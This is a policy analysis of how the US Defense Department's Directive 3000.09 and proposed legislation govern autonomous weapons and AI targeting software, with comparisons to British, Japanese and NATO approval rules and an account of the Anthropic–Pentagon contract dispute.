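American policy is more specific about nuclear weapons. Horowitz quotes the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which commits the United States to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to the president's decisions to start or stop using them. He accepts this exception because nuclear weapons are uniquely destructive. The exception weakens the case for leaving everything else flexible. For example, the department could write a strict rule for weapons that select people and still let the Phalanx fire automatically at missiles.

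In June 2026 three advocacy groups asked Congress for a stricter rule that would require a human operator to approve each target, with enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment. In their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation as ARI (2026), they complain that the phrase is "undefined" and that the department can rewrite the directive at any time without a vote in Congress. The Senate Armed Services Committee has since approved its own rules on autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association.

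The letter's proposal would settle who decides on each target, which the directive does not. It would leave other questions open, because "enough time" is as undefined as "appropriate levels". The groups want the rule to cover decisions to take a human life, so it might not affect a gun that shoots only at uncrewed drones. It would apply to Horowitz's aircraft, because the bombers have crews.

### Where an autonomous weapon system begins

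Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS question the assumption, shared by both sides of the argument about judgment, that everyone knows which machine is the weapon. They argue that officials still look for autonomy in the drone or missile, although the important decisions are moving into the software that commands it. This software combines sensor feeds, assigns targets, and determines what to strike and when.

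Bondar and Mande draw much of their evidence from Ukraine, which fields around 400 types of drone and uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month. Its Delta system connects them with satellites, acoustic sensors and reports from civilians. A typical strike still takes three to six people per drone, and Bondar and Mande think only software can reduce that number. The Pentagon is investing in the same kind of tool. In March 2026 it gave the Maven Smart System, which was built for intelligence and targeting, formal programme status and its own place in the budget process.

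One proposal would define an autonomous weapon system as any agent that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is inside a munition or is software that commands one. Its proponents think this follows the directive's own logic, which depends on what the human operator does rather than what the machine is made of. They want the armed forces to experiment with autonomy now, and they want the software to face the same testing and accountability as the weapons it commands.

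The directive's current text has a gap. Suppose a program selects a target and sends the coordinates to a missile, with no person approving the choice. The missile engages the target but did not select it, and officials might not regard the program as a weapon. They could sensibly treat the two as parts of one autonomous weapon system, but the directive takes its definition of "weapon system" from a separate military dictionary and doesn't discuss this case. The CSIS definition would remove the doubt.

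It would do less about software that only makes recommendations, as the comparison below shows. The middle column gives the most likely reading of the 2023 directive.

| Arrangement | 2023 directive | CSIS definition |
|---|---|---|
| Separate software recommends targets, and a person approves each one | Probably outside the directive | Not autonomous, because a person intervenes |
| The same software is part of the weapon, and a person approves each target | Semi-autonomous, so no senior review, but the general requirements apply | Not autonomous, for the same reason |
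| Software selects targets and sends them to a weapon with no further approval | Autonomous if officials treat the two as one system | Autonomous |

The first arrangement can be dangerous even though a person approves every strike. Suppose the army buys a decision-support system that searches surveillance video for vehicles an enemy uses to launch drones at the base. It recommends 120 targets an hour for artillery. Three analysts check them, and a proper check takes ten minutes, so they can complete 18 an hour. To keep up with the software, they could spend only 90 seconds on each target.

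If 5% of the recommendations are wrong, the software produces six wrong targets an hour. A proper check might catch four errors in five, and a 90-second check only one in five. At those rates, analysts who work at their own pace would approve a wrong target about once every five and a half hours, while analysts who keep up with the software would approve nearly five an hour. Keeping up would multiply total approvals by less than seven and wrong approvals by about 27.

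This change does not make the system autonomous, because a person still selects every target. The software would therefore not go to senior officials under either the directive's definition or the CSIS one. If it were part of the weapon, the requirement for appropriate human judgment would at least apply, and a critic could argue that 90 seconds was too short. The critic might not be able to make even that argument if the army bought the software separately.

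At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate (Oliverio, 2026). Some legislators want the directive to address this problem. In a letter about the update, Gallego (2026), a US senator, asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire, and listed targeting recommendations alongside autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Gallego also warned that an enemy might manipulate hastily fielded systems to cause an incident, hoping that an ally would then restrict American access to its bases or airspace.

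Widening the category has drawbacks. Bondar and Mande write that any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction would fall within the directive. This is much broader than their own definition and, read literally, could include a program that chooses which ammunition to deliver first. Three senior officials could not review every such program, and they would have less time for guns that select human targets. A narrower trigger for decision-support systems might be the number of recommendations each analyst has to check per hour. The army could measure this in exercises, though it might not want to publish it.

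Noah Tan, writing in Just Security, is more cautious and thinks the directive needs tighter definitions but no overhaul. Tan's article focuses on the "specific target group" that a semi-autonomous weapon may attack. In one example, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation of enemy tanks that reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. The directive doesn't make clear whether the drones may then hunt for them one by one.

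The drones could not treat every tank of that model as their target group, but the directive doesn't specify how long a group remains the same group. At 40 kilometres an hour, a tank could be anywhere within about 13 kilometres of its old position, an area of roughly 560 square kilometres. A tank that a drone finds there may belong to a different unit, or its crew may be trying to surrender. According to Tan, searching for individual tanks would arguably break the link with the original human decision, and it is unclear whether the commander who approved the attack would be responsible if the drones broke the law. The update could deal with this fairly easily, for instance by requiring fresh approval once a group has dispersed or a stated time has passed.

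Better definitions won't always let outsiders classify a weapon. Tan describes the Turkish Kargu-2 drone. Its manufacturer says a human operator controls it during precision strikes, but a 2021 UN report described its possible use in Libya to find and attack retreating forces without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone was fully autonomous, which the manufacturer disputes. To settle the question, outsiders would need to know how the forces in Libya used the drone, and they couldn't learn that from a published definition.

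Tan also wants the update to cover AI agents that plan and carry out several steps of an operation. The CSIS proposal is close to Tan's on this point, but it would write the software into the definition itself, while Tan would let the Pentagon categorize each use of AI. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump's AI mandate* argues that hard-coding human control into the systems would do more good than defining them. But someone would still need a definition to specify which systems require that control.

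### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 these questions became part of a contract dispute. In July 2025 the Department of Defense had announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. According to press reports cited by the Congressional Research Service, American forces used Anthropic's model Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic reportedly asked how the department was using Claude, and officials began to worry that the company would try to block some uses. The officials asked AI companies to permit the use of their models for "all lawful purposes".

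Anthropic was reportedly willing to adapt its policies but refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence, but he objected that current frontier AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous ones.

On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then directed his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk and to bar defence contractors from working with it. Anthropic went to court on 9 March. A district judge temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March. On 8 April, however, an appeals court denied the company's request for a stay, which according to the Congressional Research Service undid the first ruling.

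The directive partly supports the Pentagon's position. A new weapon that used Claude to select targets would have to pass realistic tests and, unless exempt, senior review. If Amodei was right about reliability, a careful review should reject the weapon anyway. Officials also have reason to worry about depending on a supplier that may object to a mission. Bondar and Mande argue, for example, that the government should own the software that commands its drones, so that a chief executive's decisions cannot affect it.

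The directive could not give Anthropic the assurance it wanted. It does not ban any type of weapon or set a reliability figure, so officials could approve a system that the company's engineers thought was unready. The department was not publicly known to be using Claude or any other frontier model inside an autonomous weapon, so the dispute was about future weapons and who would decide when the technology was good enough for them.

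They also lacked a common vocabulary. The directive's glossary defines "autonomous weapon system" but not "fully autonomous weapon". The Congressional Research Service uses "full autonomy" for weapons with no human in or on the loop, as opposed to weapons that an operator can monitor and stop. Under the directive, both kinds are autonomous. If a contract prohibited "fully autonomous weapons" without defining them, the army and its supplier could disagree about whether it allowed the base-defence gun.

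The Pentagon quickly reached a deal with OpenAI, which agreed to "any lawful use" of its products, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing*. That phrase alone is a weaker limit than the directive, because the directive is department policy and a service that fielded a weapon without the required senior review would violate the policy but perhaps no statute. The three advocacy groups told Congress that federal law does not clearly stop AI-enabled weapons from selecting and killing a person without real human control.

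A supplier can get more protection by writing the directive into its contract, especially if the contract names the version of 25 January 2023. Those requirements would then continue to apply to the supplier's products even after the department updated the directive, whereas a reference to the directive "as amended" would let the department change the supplier's terms by rewriting its own policy. The supplier could check compliance only if the contract also gave it access to some record of the reviews.

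Human Rights Watch also says that a January 2026 Pentagon memo on AI "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate human judgment. In April, however, the Congressional Research Service still described the requirement as part of the directive. A supplier or foreign government that read only the memo could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the requirement was gone.

Foreign governments have a further reason for caution, because the directive applies only to the Department of Defense. The department's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* presented the 2023 revision as a sign of its commitment to being a "transparent global leader", and Horowitz thinks the directive gives other countries a model for their own policies. Human Rights Watch notes, however, that the directive does not cover the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones.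 A country attacked by an American autonomous drone could not assume that anyone had reviewed the weapon under the directive until it knew which agency was responsible.

### What counts as good enough

The directive specifies who must approve a gun that selects people as targets, and requires approval before formal development and again before fielding. Two readers could still disagree about whether the gun should pass, because the directive gives no figure for "sufficient confidence", a phrase Human Rights Watch counts six times in the 2023 version, or for "acceptable levels" of unintended engagements. Scharre expected the department's planned minimum thresholds to help answer how safe an autonomous weapon must be, but the directive does not require the department to publish them.

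Horowitz writes that autonomous weapons should carry the same minimal risk of accidents as other weapons. To apply this standard, officials would still have to choose which other weapon to compare against. An automatic mode that fired on one friendly aircraft in 250 would compare well with soldiers who fired on one in 100, but poorly with an older missile system that fired on one in 1,000.

Human Rights Watch and the Pentagon also disagree about what counts as a failure. The 2012 directive defined an unintended engagement as a use of force "resulting in damage to" people or objects that operators did not mean to target. The 2023 version refers to force "against" them. Suppose the gun hits the right drone, and the wreckage cuts the power to a hospital. Human Rights Watch fears that the new wording excludes such harm, although an official told campaigners that the department meant to broaden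 the definition. The definition still includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow, so the power cut could count if someone judged it excessive. Two testers with the same trial records could therefore report different failure rates for the same gun.

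## Waivers, revisions and reports on compliance

Even a directive with no vague phrases would describe only what officials are supposed to do. The Pentagon can waive its rules for a particular weapon or revise them for all weapons. It could also break them without the public finding out, because it releases almost nothing about individual reviews.

### Waiving the senior review

The Deputy Secretary of Defense, the department's second-highest official, can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Suppose the army wants to field the version of the base-defence gun that sits on a vehicle and fires with nobody watching. Drones are killing soldiers in convoys, and the three officials are still waiting for test results. With a waiver, the army could send the gun out at once. If the review would have taken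 another four months and the gun saves two soldiers a week, the waiver saves about 35 lives. But if the gun has a fault that the review would have caught, it could shoot down a transport aircraft and kill as many people.

The waiver doesn't cover the legal review, so lawyers would still have to examine the gun before the army fielded it. The requirements for realistic testing and appropriate human judgment would also still apply, because they cover every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, whether or not it needs senior review. The army would skip only the senior review, which is done by officials outside its chain of command. That review is most valuable in an emergency, when the army's own testers are under the most pressure to finish.

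The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which requires a new version of the directive, contains a tighter waiver for another purpose. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An agency head can make an exception for no more than a year and must report it in writing to two presidential advisers within 30 days. The same time limit and reporting requirement would suit a waiver of the senior review. The army would then have a year to take the gun through the review or withdraw it.

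### The order to rewrite the directive

President Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026. It gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires an annual review of the directive because AI capabilities are changing so quickly. The update must fit the memorandum's general policy of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" while ensuring that AI systems are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The White House did not specify which parts of the directive should change. The department could probably justify shortening the senior review to remove a barrier, or lengthening it to make weapons more reliable.

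NSPM-11 also ordered a classified annex within 90 days. The annex is part of the memorandum, not the directive, so the directive can stay public. Still, a foreign government can't rule out that the annex contains instructions on autonomous weapons. The 2024 memorandum that NSPM-11 replaced also had a classified annex, so this uncertainty isn't new.

The deadline for the directive was 3 September. By early December no new text had appeared, and no news report had described one. The department may be late, or it may have issued an update without publishing it, so readers outside the government have only the 2023 text and cannot be sure it is still in force. Annual reviews would keep the directive more up to date with the technology, but they could make this a regular problem. Suppliers and allies would have to check every year what had changed, and they could do so only if the department published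 each version and left the old ones online.

A week after the order, Gallego (2026) sent Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth six questions about the update and asked for answers by 26 June. Apart from the question about friendly fire, they covered these points:

- whether the department has assessed if adversaries want to use incidents with autonomous weapons to cost the United States its access to allied territory
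- how it balances rapid adoption against the risk that an enemy will manipulate the weapons
- what protects civilians in countries that host American forces
- whether allies receive briefings about autonomous weapons in or crossing their territory, and how often
- which staff work on preventing and responding to civilian harm from these weapons, including at the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group

The department could safely answer some of these questions in public. An attacker gains nothing from learning how many people work on preventing civilian harm, or that allies get a briefing every six months. Publishing the assessment of adversaries' plans, however, could reveal what American intelligence knows. Hegseth's office had not replied when NOTUS interviewed Gallego the following week, and it is unclear whether it replied later.

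### Triggers based on use

NSPM-11 also rescinded National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden signed in October 2024, and its "associated guidance". That guidance presumably includes the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, which the Biden White House published with the memorandum. The framework's triggers depended on what an agency used AI for, whereas the directive's depend mainly on what a weapon can do and what it shoots at.

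The framework prohibited some uses of AI. Agencies could not, for example, use it to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or to remove humans from steps critical to the president's decisions about using nuclear weapons. Agencies could pursue a second list of high-impact uses if they added safeguards such as risk assessments, testing and human oversight. This list included identifying people in real time for military action based only on biometric data, and classifying someone as a suspected terrorist.

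Anyone could check a reported use of AI against these lists, which is harder to do with the directive because it names no forbidden weapon. The lists also covered software that isn't part of a weapon. One entry barred agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless they had tested it rigorously and trained staff oversaw the estimates. That entry would have applied to a program that counts the people near a drone launch site, but the directive probably doesn't cover such a program.

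The framework's wording left gaps, however. An agency that identified people "solely" from their faces had to add safeguards, but one that also used their phones' locations might argue that it was exempt. An agency's chief AI officer could also waive safeguards for high-impact uses. The framework lasted less than 20 months, because one president could cancel what another had issued.

*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the American privacy group EPIC, argues that the new memorandum, NSPM-11, only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. But the memorandum ordered a replacement policy within 90 days, which should match the rules for civilian agencies as far as appropriate. Those rules have their own category of high-impact AI, so requirements triggered by how AI is used may return.

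### What outsiders know about individual reviews

In 2019, seven years after the directive was issued, a Pentagon official stated that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. The department might not have been developing any weapons that would need it, or those it was developing might all have been exempt. Programme managers might also not have checked whether their weapons needed review, since the acquisition process did not yet prompt them to. A rival would find the first explanation more reassuring than the last, but could not tell from the statement which was true.

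When the department released the revised directive in 2023, officials refused to discuss any system. Senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has lethal autonomous weapons or is developing them, according to the Congressional Research Service. The refusal is understandable, since confirming a single review could expose a secret programme. But because the department had once said that the number was zero, a suspicious reader could take its later silence to mean that the number had risen.

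A government could avoid this by publishing the same few totals every year, however high or low they were. Suppose officials reviewed six weapons, approved three, sent two back for more work and rejected one, while granting no waivers and recording 40 exemptions. A rival would learn that the review sometimes stops a weapon, but not which weapon or why. Legislators could ask why there were so many exemptions. If the totals were small enough to expose a programme, the department could combine two or three years of them, though this would delay publication.

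### What the Pentagon must tell Congress

Legislators are entitled to more information than the public. Three annual defence acts have required the Pentagon to report to them, and the Congressional Research Service lists the requirements as follows.

| Provision | What the Pentagon must report | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Section 251 of the act for fiscal year 2024 | Any change to Directive 3000.09, with a description and the reasons | Within 30 days |
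| Section 1066 of the act for fiscal year 2025 | The approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems | Every year through 31 December 2029 |
| Section 1061 of the act for fiscal year 2026 | Any waiver issued under the directive | For each waiver |

The duty to report waivers may last longest, because the U.S. Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* puts it in the permanent US Code, while the annual reports end in 2029. Since changes to the directive must also be reported, the defence committees may already know whether Hegseth has updated it. If he signed a new directive on the day of his deadline, they should have heard by 3 October, even if the public has not.

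None of the three duties clearly covers exemptions. The annual report could leave out operator-supervised weapons, such as the gun at the staffed base, if the Pentagon defines lethal autonomous weapons as the Congressional Research Service does. The gun wouldn't need a waiver either, because it is exempt from the review. The army could buy hundreds of these guns without having to tell Congress under these provisions, whether or not it classified them correctly.

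Nor do the duties guarantee publication, because the statute on posting reports to Congress online doesn't oblige the department to post classified ones.

### The 2027 defence bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to write the directive's review into law. Its draft of the annual defence policy bill, the U.S. Senate's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), reached the full Senate on 15 June. The Arms Control Association reports that most of the draft's language on autonomous weapons comes from a bill by two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the committee's Republican majority accepted.

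The draft keeps the directive's phrase about appropriate human judgment, but adds a requirement for "ultimate human responsibility". According to the definition quoted in Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), a commander or operator must be able to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate the use of force by the system". They must also be able to ensure that the system complies with the law, and understand the situation in which it operates. A missile that nobody can call back after launch might not meet this definition, although it could satisfy the directive.

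Weapons would also need a fail-safe way to return to manual control, and would have to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets. If the gun shot at a helicopter, investigators could then check whether the classifier had mistaken it for a drone or the radio query had failed. Under the Coons-Reed text, published by the U.S. Senate (2026), operators must be able to deactivate a system that behaves illegally, whereas the department's existing principle mentions only unintended behaviour.

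The committee's draft covers AI used in targeting as well as weapons. Officials would sort systems into two tiers by the risk to troops and civilians, and decide what human judgment each tier requires. This could cover separate targeting software, which the directive may miss. It would also make "appropriate" less vague, at least if the department published the tiers. But Just Security notes that the Senate proposals behind the draft don't specify how much time operators need for their judgment to count as a safeguard.

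Reviewers would check the design twice, before development and before fielding, for human oversight and for risks to people and objects that are not targets. The separate check on those risks before fielding would be new. The draft also requires tests to show that the weapon works in realistic conditions and resists interference.

A new repository would record failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are useful because they usually outnumber accidents. If the gun's operators stop nine out of ten wrong shots, the repository will contain nine near misses for every accident, and engineers may find the fault before anyone dies. Congress would receive incident reports and details of safety tests, according to NOTUS. The public would depend on what Congress or the department chose to release.

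Elissa Slotkin's separate bill would forbid autonomous weapons from using lethal force without appropriate human judgment, but let the secretary waive the ban in "extraordinary circumstances" if the weapon made no more errors than trained human operators. An automatic mode that fired on fewer friendly aircraft than soldiers do would meet that condition. The Maven targeting system would not have met it in early trials, when it identified tanks correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. The committee adopted Slotkin's ban without the waiver. This removed an exception, but it also removed the only condition that testers could measure, so the ban depends on how "appropriate" is interpreted.

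The Coons-Reed bill would exempt some supervised weapons from legal and review requirements if the secretary found them "safer and more reliable" than the alternatives and Congress, once notified, did not object. John Ramming Chappell of the Center for Civilians in Conflict told Responsible Statecraft that he would rather require Congress to vote to allow a system than rely on waivers limited only by presidential determinations and reports. His version would put legislators on record and would come close to a ban in practice, given how much difficulty Congress has had passing this bill.

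The version that the House of Representatives passed on 22 July, by 216 votes to 212, leaves more to the Pentagon. One section requires an update to Directive 3000.09. The update must cover responsibility, testing, training and human intervention, and must extend to AI that recommends or materially influences decisions about using force. Another section requires a programme for reporting incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems.

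The bill's main obstacles have little to do with AI. Lee (2026) explains in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* that Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version in July because they oppose the war in Iran. House Republicans also arranged to attach a voter-identification bill that lacks enough votes in the Senate. Trump had said he would sign no other legislation until he received that bill.

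In September, POGO (2026) expected negotiators from both chambers to start work on a compromise. It thought they might use the Senate committee's draft, because the full Senate's 50–46 vote to take it up had fallen short of the number needed. In October, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include strong rules on AI (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, 2026). Congress was still weighing other additions to the bill on 3 December, The Washington Sun reported, and no final text was public. If the bill has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and the next Congress will have to start again.

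### Statute or directive

Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, argued for flexibility, telling NOTUS that a policy on this technology may be outdated within six months. A statute that defined an autonomous weapon too narrowly might not cover the command software that worries CSIS, and only another act of Congress could correct it. Michael Horowitz said his team had drafted the 2023 directive so that it could adapt to new technologies. He was not especially worried about an update, because he trusts the armed forces to want reliable weapons.

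The department hasn't used this flexibility much. More than ten years passed between the first version of the directive and its first major revision, and there hasn't been another yet. Congress passes a defence act every year and has added a reporting duty on autonomous weapons in each of the last three. But its procedure is also slow, because a dispute over Iran or voting rules can delay weapons provisions that both parties support.

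The better argument for a statute is that a president cannot cancel it by memorandum, the way the 2024 framework was cancelled. A statute also has to be public, apart from any classified annex, whereas the department can issue a directive that only its own staff can read. Horowitz himself thinks Congress could usefully put the human role in decisions about force into law. Congress could reasonably set who must approve a weapon and what the department must disclose, while the department writes and updates the test methods.

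A statute can still fail in practice. An earlier defence act created a steering committee on AI without dedicated staff or money, and the Institute for Law & AI argues that its busy senior members may delegate the work to subordinates, who could write a report that satisfies Congress while postponing the difficult disagreements. The same could happen to the annual report on lethal autonomous weapons. One critic quoted by Responsible Statecraft asks what penalties anyone would face for breaking the new rules.

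### Fewer testers and new managers

The Senate committee's draft would give the Pentagon's test office more work, despite deep cuts to its staff and proposed budget. The published approval steps could stay the same while approvals were based on less evidence. If the office once had four people to examine the gun's trial records and now has one, the three approvers would still receive a report, and an outsider would see no change in the procedure.

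Responsibility for buying and using autonomous systems is also moving. In *Under new management*, Williams (2026) reported in July that Hegseth had ordered the creation of a "direct reporting portfolio manager" for unmanned offensive and defensive systems. On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters.

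*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the one-page memo of 30 November that sets the timetable. The department plans to consult Congress by 31 December on powers that include acquisition, nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command in initial operation by 1 October. If Congress doesn't legislate, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". A single headquarters could apply the directive more consistently than separate programmes do. But the command's mission is to build uncrewed systems quickly and cheaply, so it would have the same interest in quick approval as the programmes it absorbs.

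The 2023 directive requires the military services to arrange legal reviews of the weapons they acquire. It gives no duties to the new command, which did not exist when it was written, so if the command starts buying weapons, somebody will have to decide who arranges their reviews and documents their exemptions. The update could settle this. Until then, an American officer buying the gun would have to follow the directive, any unpublished successor, the memo on counter-drone weapons that Vincent obtained in November and whatever instructions the new command issues. Of the documents known to exist, the department has officially published only the directive.

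## What other governments and alliances publish

Outside the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan appear to publish the fullest rules on approving military AI. Both countries' rules cover systems that Directive 3000.09 leaves out, but both governments withhold something that outsiders would need to predict a decision. NATO, China and Russia publish much less. The documents are easier to compare if we ask whether each one states a minimum standard, names an approving authority, defines triggers and reports any results.

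### The United Kingdom

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936, sets rules for every defence project that includes AI, from early research to disposal. It covers software that recognises objects in surveillance images, suggests courses of action or plans logistics, as well as language models that help with human resources. It excludes search engines, predictive text and low-risk office tools. A program that recommends targets to analysts would come under the British rules, though it may fall outside the American directive.

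The ministry declines to list acceptable and unacceptable systems. In its view, compliance depends on how a system does its job, and a change in design or use could make almost any concept acceptable. But it insists on "meaningful human control", a phrase the United States opposes.

Each use of AI gets an ethical risk rating, which combines the likelihood of harm with its impact. The rating determines who must approve the project.

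| Ethical risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The Second Permanent Under Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or exceptionally a minister |
| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation that holds the budget, such as the Army, which may delegate the decision |

A project can therefore reach ministers even if it costs too little to need their approval on financial grounds. Suppose the supplier of the base-defence gun offers a cheap software update that lets the gun select people as targets. The update would fall below the spending threshold, but it should still go to ministers because of its risk rating.

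The rating depends on residual risk, the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended. Suppose the gun would fire on a friendly aircraft once in 40 years with no safeguard, and the radio query reduces this to once in 1,000 years. The project team would rate the gun on the second figure, which might keep the decision within the Army. If the query failed half the time, the true figure would be once in 80 years, and someone more senior should perhaps have decided. Rating the gun without its safeguards would avoid this problem, but would probably send most weapons to the top of the ministry. It is also easier for an outsider to check whether a gun shoots at people, which matters under the American directive, than to check how well its safeguards will work.

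JSP 936 also calls for "special attention" to AI used in kinetic effects (physical force, such as gunfire) and in novel and contentious applications. These are the closest British equivalents to the directive's triggers. Staff must refer special attention applications "and any AI-enabled projects" to the ministry's Defence AI and Autonomy Unit where the ethical risk warrants ownership at the top of the department. The wording leaves unclear whether that risk condition applies to special attention applications, so the rule could cover every gun that uses AI or only those with a high risk rating.

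The method for working out the rating is in Part 2 of JSP 936. Part 2 is not currently available to the public, according to AI Knowledge Tree's *Supporting Resources*, a page from a project with the ministry's research laboratory. Outsiders can therefore see who approves a "major" risk but not what makes a risk major. Withholding the method seems a poor choice, since an attacker would learn little about any particular gun from general criteria for rating risks.

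### What evidence British approvers need

The ministry requires each team to set performance targets for the conditions in which it will use the AI, and to show that the system meets them. The more serious the consequences of failure, the more confident the team must be. The ministry states that it will not provide a scale of dependability.

Where AI replaces people or older equipment, the team may be able to argue that the new system is "globally at least equivalent". The gun's automatic mode could pass this test by making fewer mistakes than soldiers, even if it did not meet a fixed limit. The ministry can publish such a test without revealing a number, but the result is only as reliable as the measurements of the soldiers' mistakes.

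The rules are firmer about methods. Teams must keep separate data for training, testing and verification, and a separate team uses the verification data to check the model. They must test the system at the edges of its intended conditions and show that it behaves safely outside them. After retraining, they must test old abilities as well as new ones, in case the gun can now recognise a new drone but can no longer recognise a helicopter. If good evidence is so hard to get that too much risk remains, the ministry must not use AI for the job.

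Suppliers must show that they have suitable staff, processes and experience, and must justify their use of other companies' software. The origin of all training and test data must be documented. Those drafting contracts should consider giving the ministry access to data and algorithms as well as the finished model, so officials may see proprietary details withheld from the public. Foreign AI must also meet British policy, so American approval of the gun would not be enough. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that the Defence AI Centre has published a handbook that helps suppliers understand what evidence the ministry expects.

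The executive board of each budget-holding organisation must send the Second Permanent Under Secretary a yearly statement of AI ethical assurance, with evidence that auditors can check. JSP 936 does not require the ministry to publish these statements. The ministry has published *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a report on the work of the senior officers responsible for AI in each organisation. It also publishes minutes of its AI Ethics Advisory Panel (2024), which record briefings by the Army and the Submarine Delivery Agency on putting the policy into practice. The minutes also note that "Responsible AI is not free", because training and technical assurance cost money.

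Some projects may not meet the published rules. The cover note calls the rules in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were unfinished. Teams that cannot yet comply are expected to understand the risk and plan how they will comply. The ministry promised to review the document at least every two years, with a review due by November 2026.

### Japan

On 6 June 2025, Japan's defence minister, Gen Nakatani, announced the Ministry of Defense's *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development* (2025), which sets rules for AI in defence equipment. He linked the ministry's interest in AI to new ways of fighting and a rapidly shrinking population (Ministry of Defense, *Press Conference by Defense Minister Nakatani on Friday, June 6, 2025*, 2025). The guideline is meant partly to let companies know what to expect before they join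 a project.

The guideline sorts systems only by whether the AI's output affects a function with destructive capability. If it doesn't, the system is low-risk and the project office assesses it itself. If it does, the project needs a legal and policy review before work starts. The ministry cancels a project that fails this review. A project that passes is classed as high-risk and must go through technical reviews at milestones, such as before officials approve the design, testing starts or operations begin.

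Under this trigger, the base-defence gun would need the full process in both modes, because the classifier's output affects what the gun shoots at even when an operator selects the targets. The same gun at a staffed American base would be exempt from senior review. It is less clear whether a separate program that recommends targets would need the full process. The question concerns destructive functions "within the system in which the equipment is included", so the answer may depend on whether officials count the program and the artillery as one system.

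Japan's legal and policy review requires that the weapon be usable in accordance with international and domestic law, and that it not be a lethal autonomous weapon that operates "completely without human involvement". The Japanese guideline thus bans a type of weapon, while the American directive does not. But the ban may not cover a gun that a commander switches on and leaves unsupervised for an hour, because the commander has been involved to some extent. Reviewers must also ask whether the concept allows an "appropriate level of human judgment", a phrase the guideline defines no better than the directive does.

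The guideline sets seven technical requirements, covering human responsibility, operators' understanding, fairness, verifiability, reliability, safety and legal compliance. Reviewers check, for example, whether the design discourages operators from relying too heavily on the AI, and whether developers considered early use of data that simulates real operations. None of the requirements contains a number. Biases, for instance, must not exceed "an acceptable level", which the guideline does not specify.

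It also doesn't name an approving official. Legal experts and the responsible offices take part in the first review, while internal AI specialists carry out the technical one and consult outsiders if necessary. The ministry planned to set out the detailed procedures separately. Its summary, *The Significance of Establishing Guidelines for Responsible AI Application* (2025), shows government meetings reviewing a project manager, but not who chairs them or how senior they are. The British rules, by contrast, name the approvers but not the criteria for sending a project to them.

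The guideline covers machine learning in research and development, mainly in prototypes. If Japan bought a finished gun from an ally, these reviews might not apply. Projects already under way would be handled case by case.

The summary identifies some programmes that use AI, including an uncrewed combat support vessel due to run until the 2030 fiscal year and a set of ground vehicles whose tasks include destroying enemy vehicles. It doesn't give their risk classifications. Since the ministry has already disclosed the projects and their dates, it could probably add "high-risk, legal review completed" without telling an enemy much.

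An appendix to the Japanese document shows how developers might meet the technical requirements with tools from the US Department of Defense's Responsible AI Toolkit. It lists 14 tools, including one that detects when incoming data no longer resembles the training data. Japan could reuse the toolkit because the department had published it.

### NATO, China and Russia

In 2021 NATO adopted six principles for the use of AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. It published them in a summary of its first AI strategy and released a summary of a revised strategy in July 2024. The principles don't specify error rates, approvers or triggers, partly because NATO's members buy most of its weapons and make their own decisions about them.

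A common certification standard would help allies more. In February 2023 NATO announced that its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board would develop one, aiming to finish it by the end of the year. In November 2024 the UK Ministry of Defence still described the standard as under development.

NATO also buys some AI itself. In 2025 it acquired a version of the Maven Smart System for its military headquarters and announced that the purchase had taken only six months from the statement of requirements. The announcement did not include any tests that the software had to pass.

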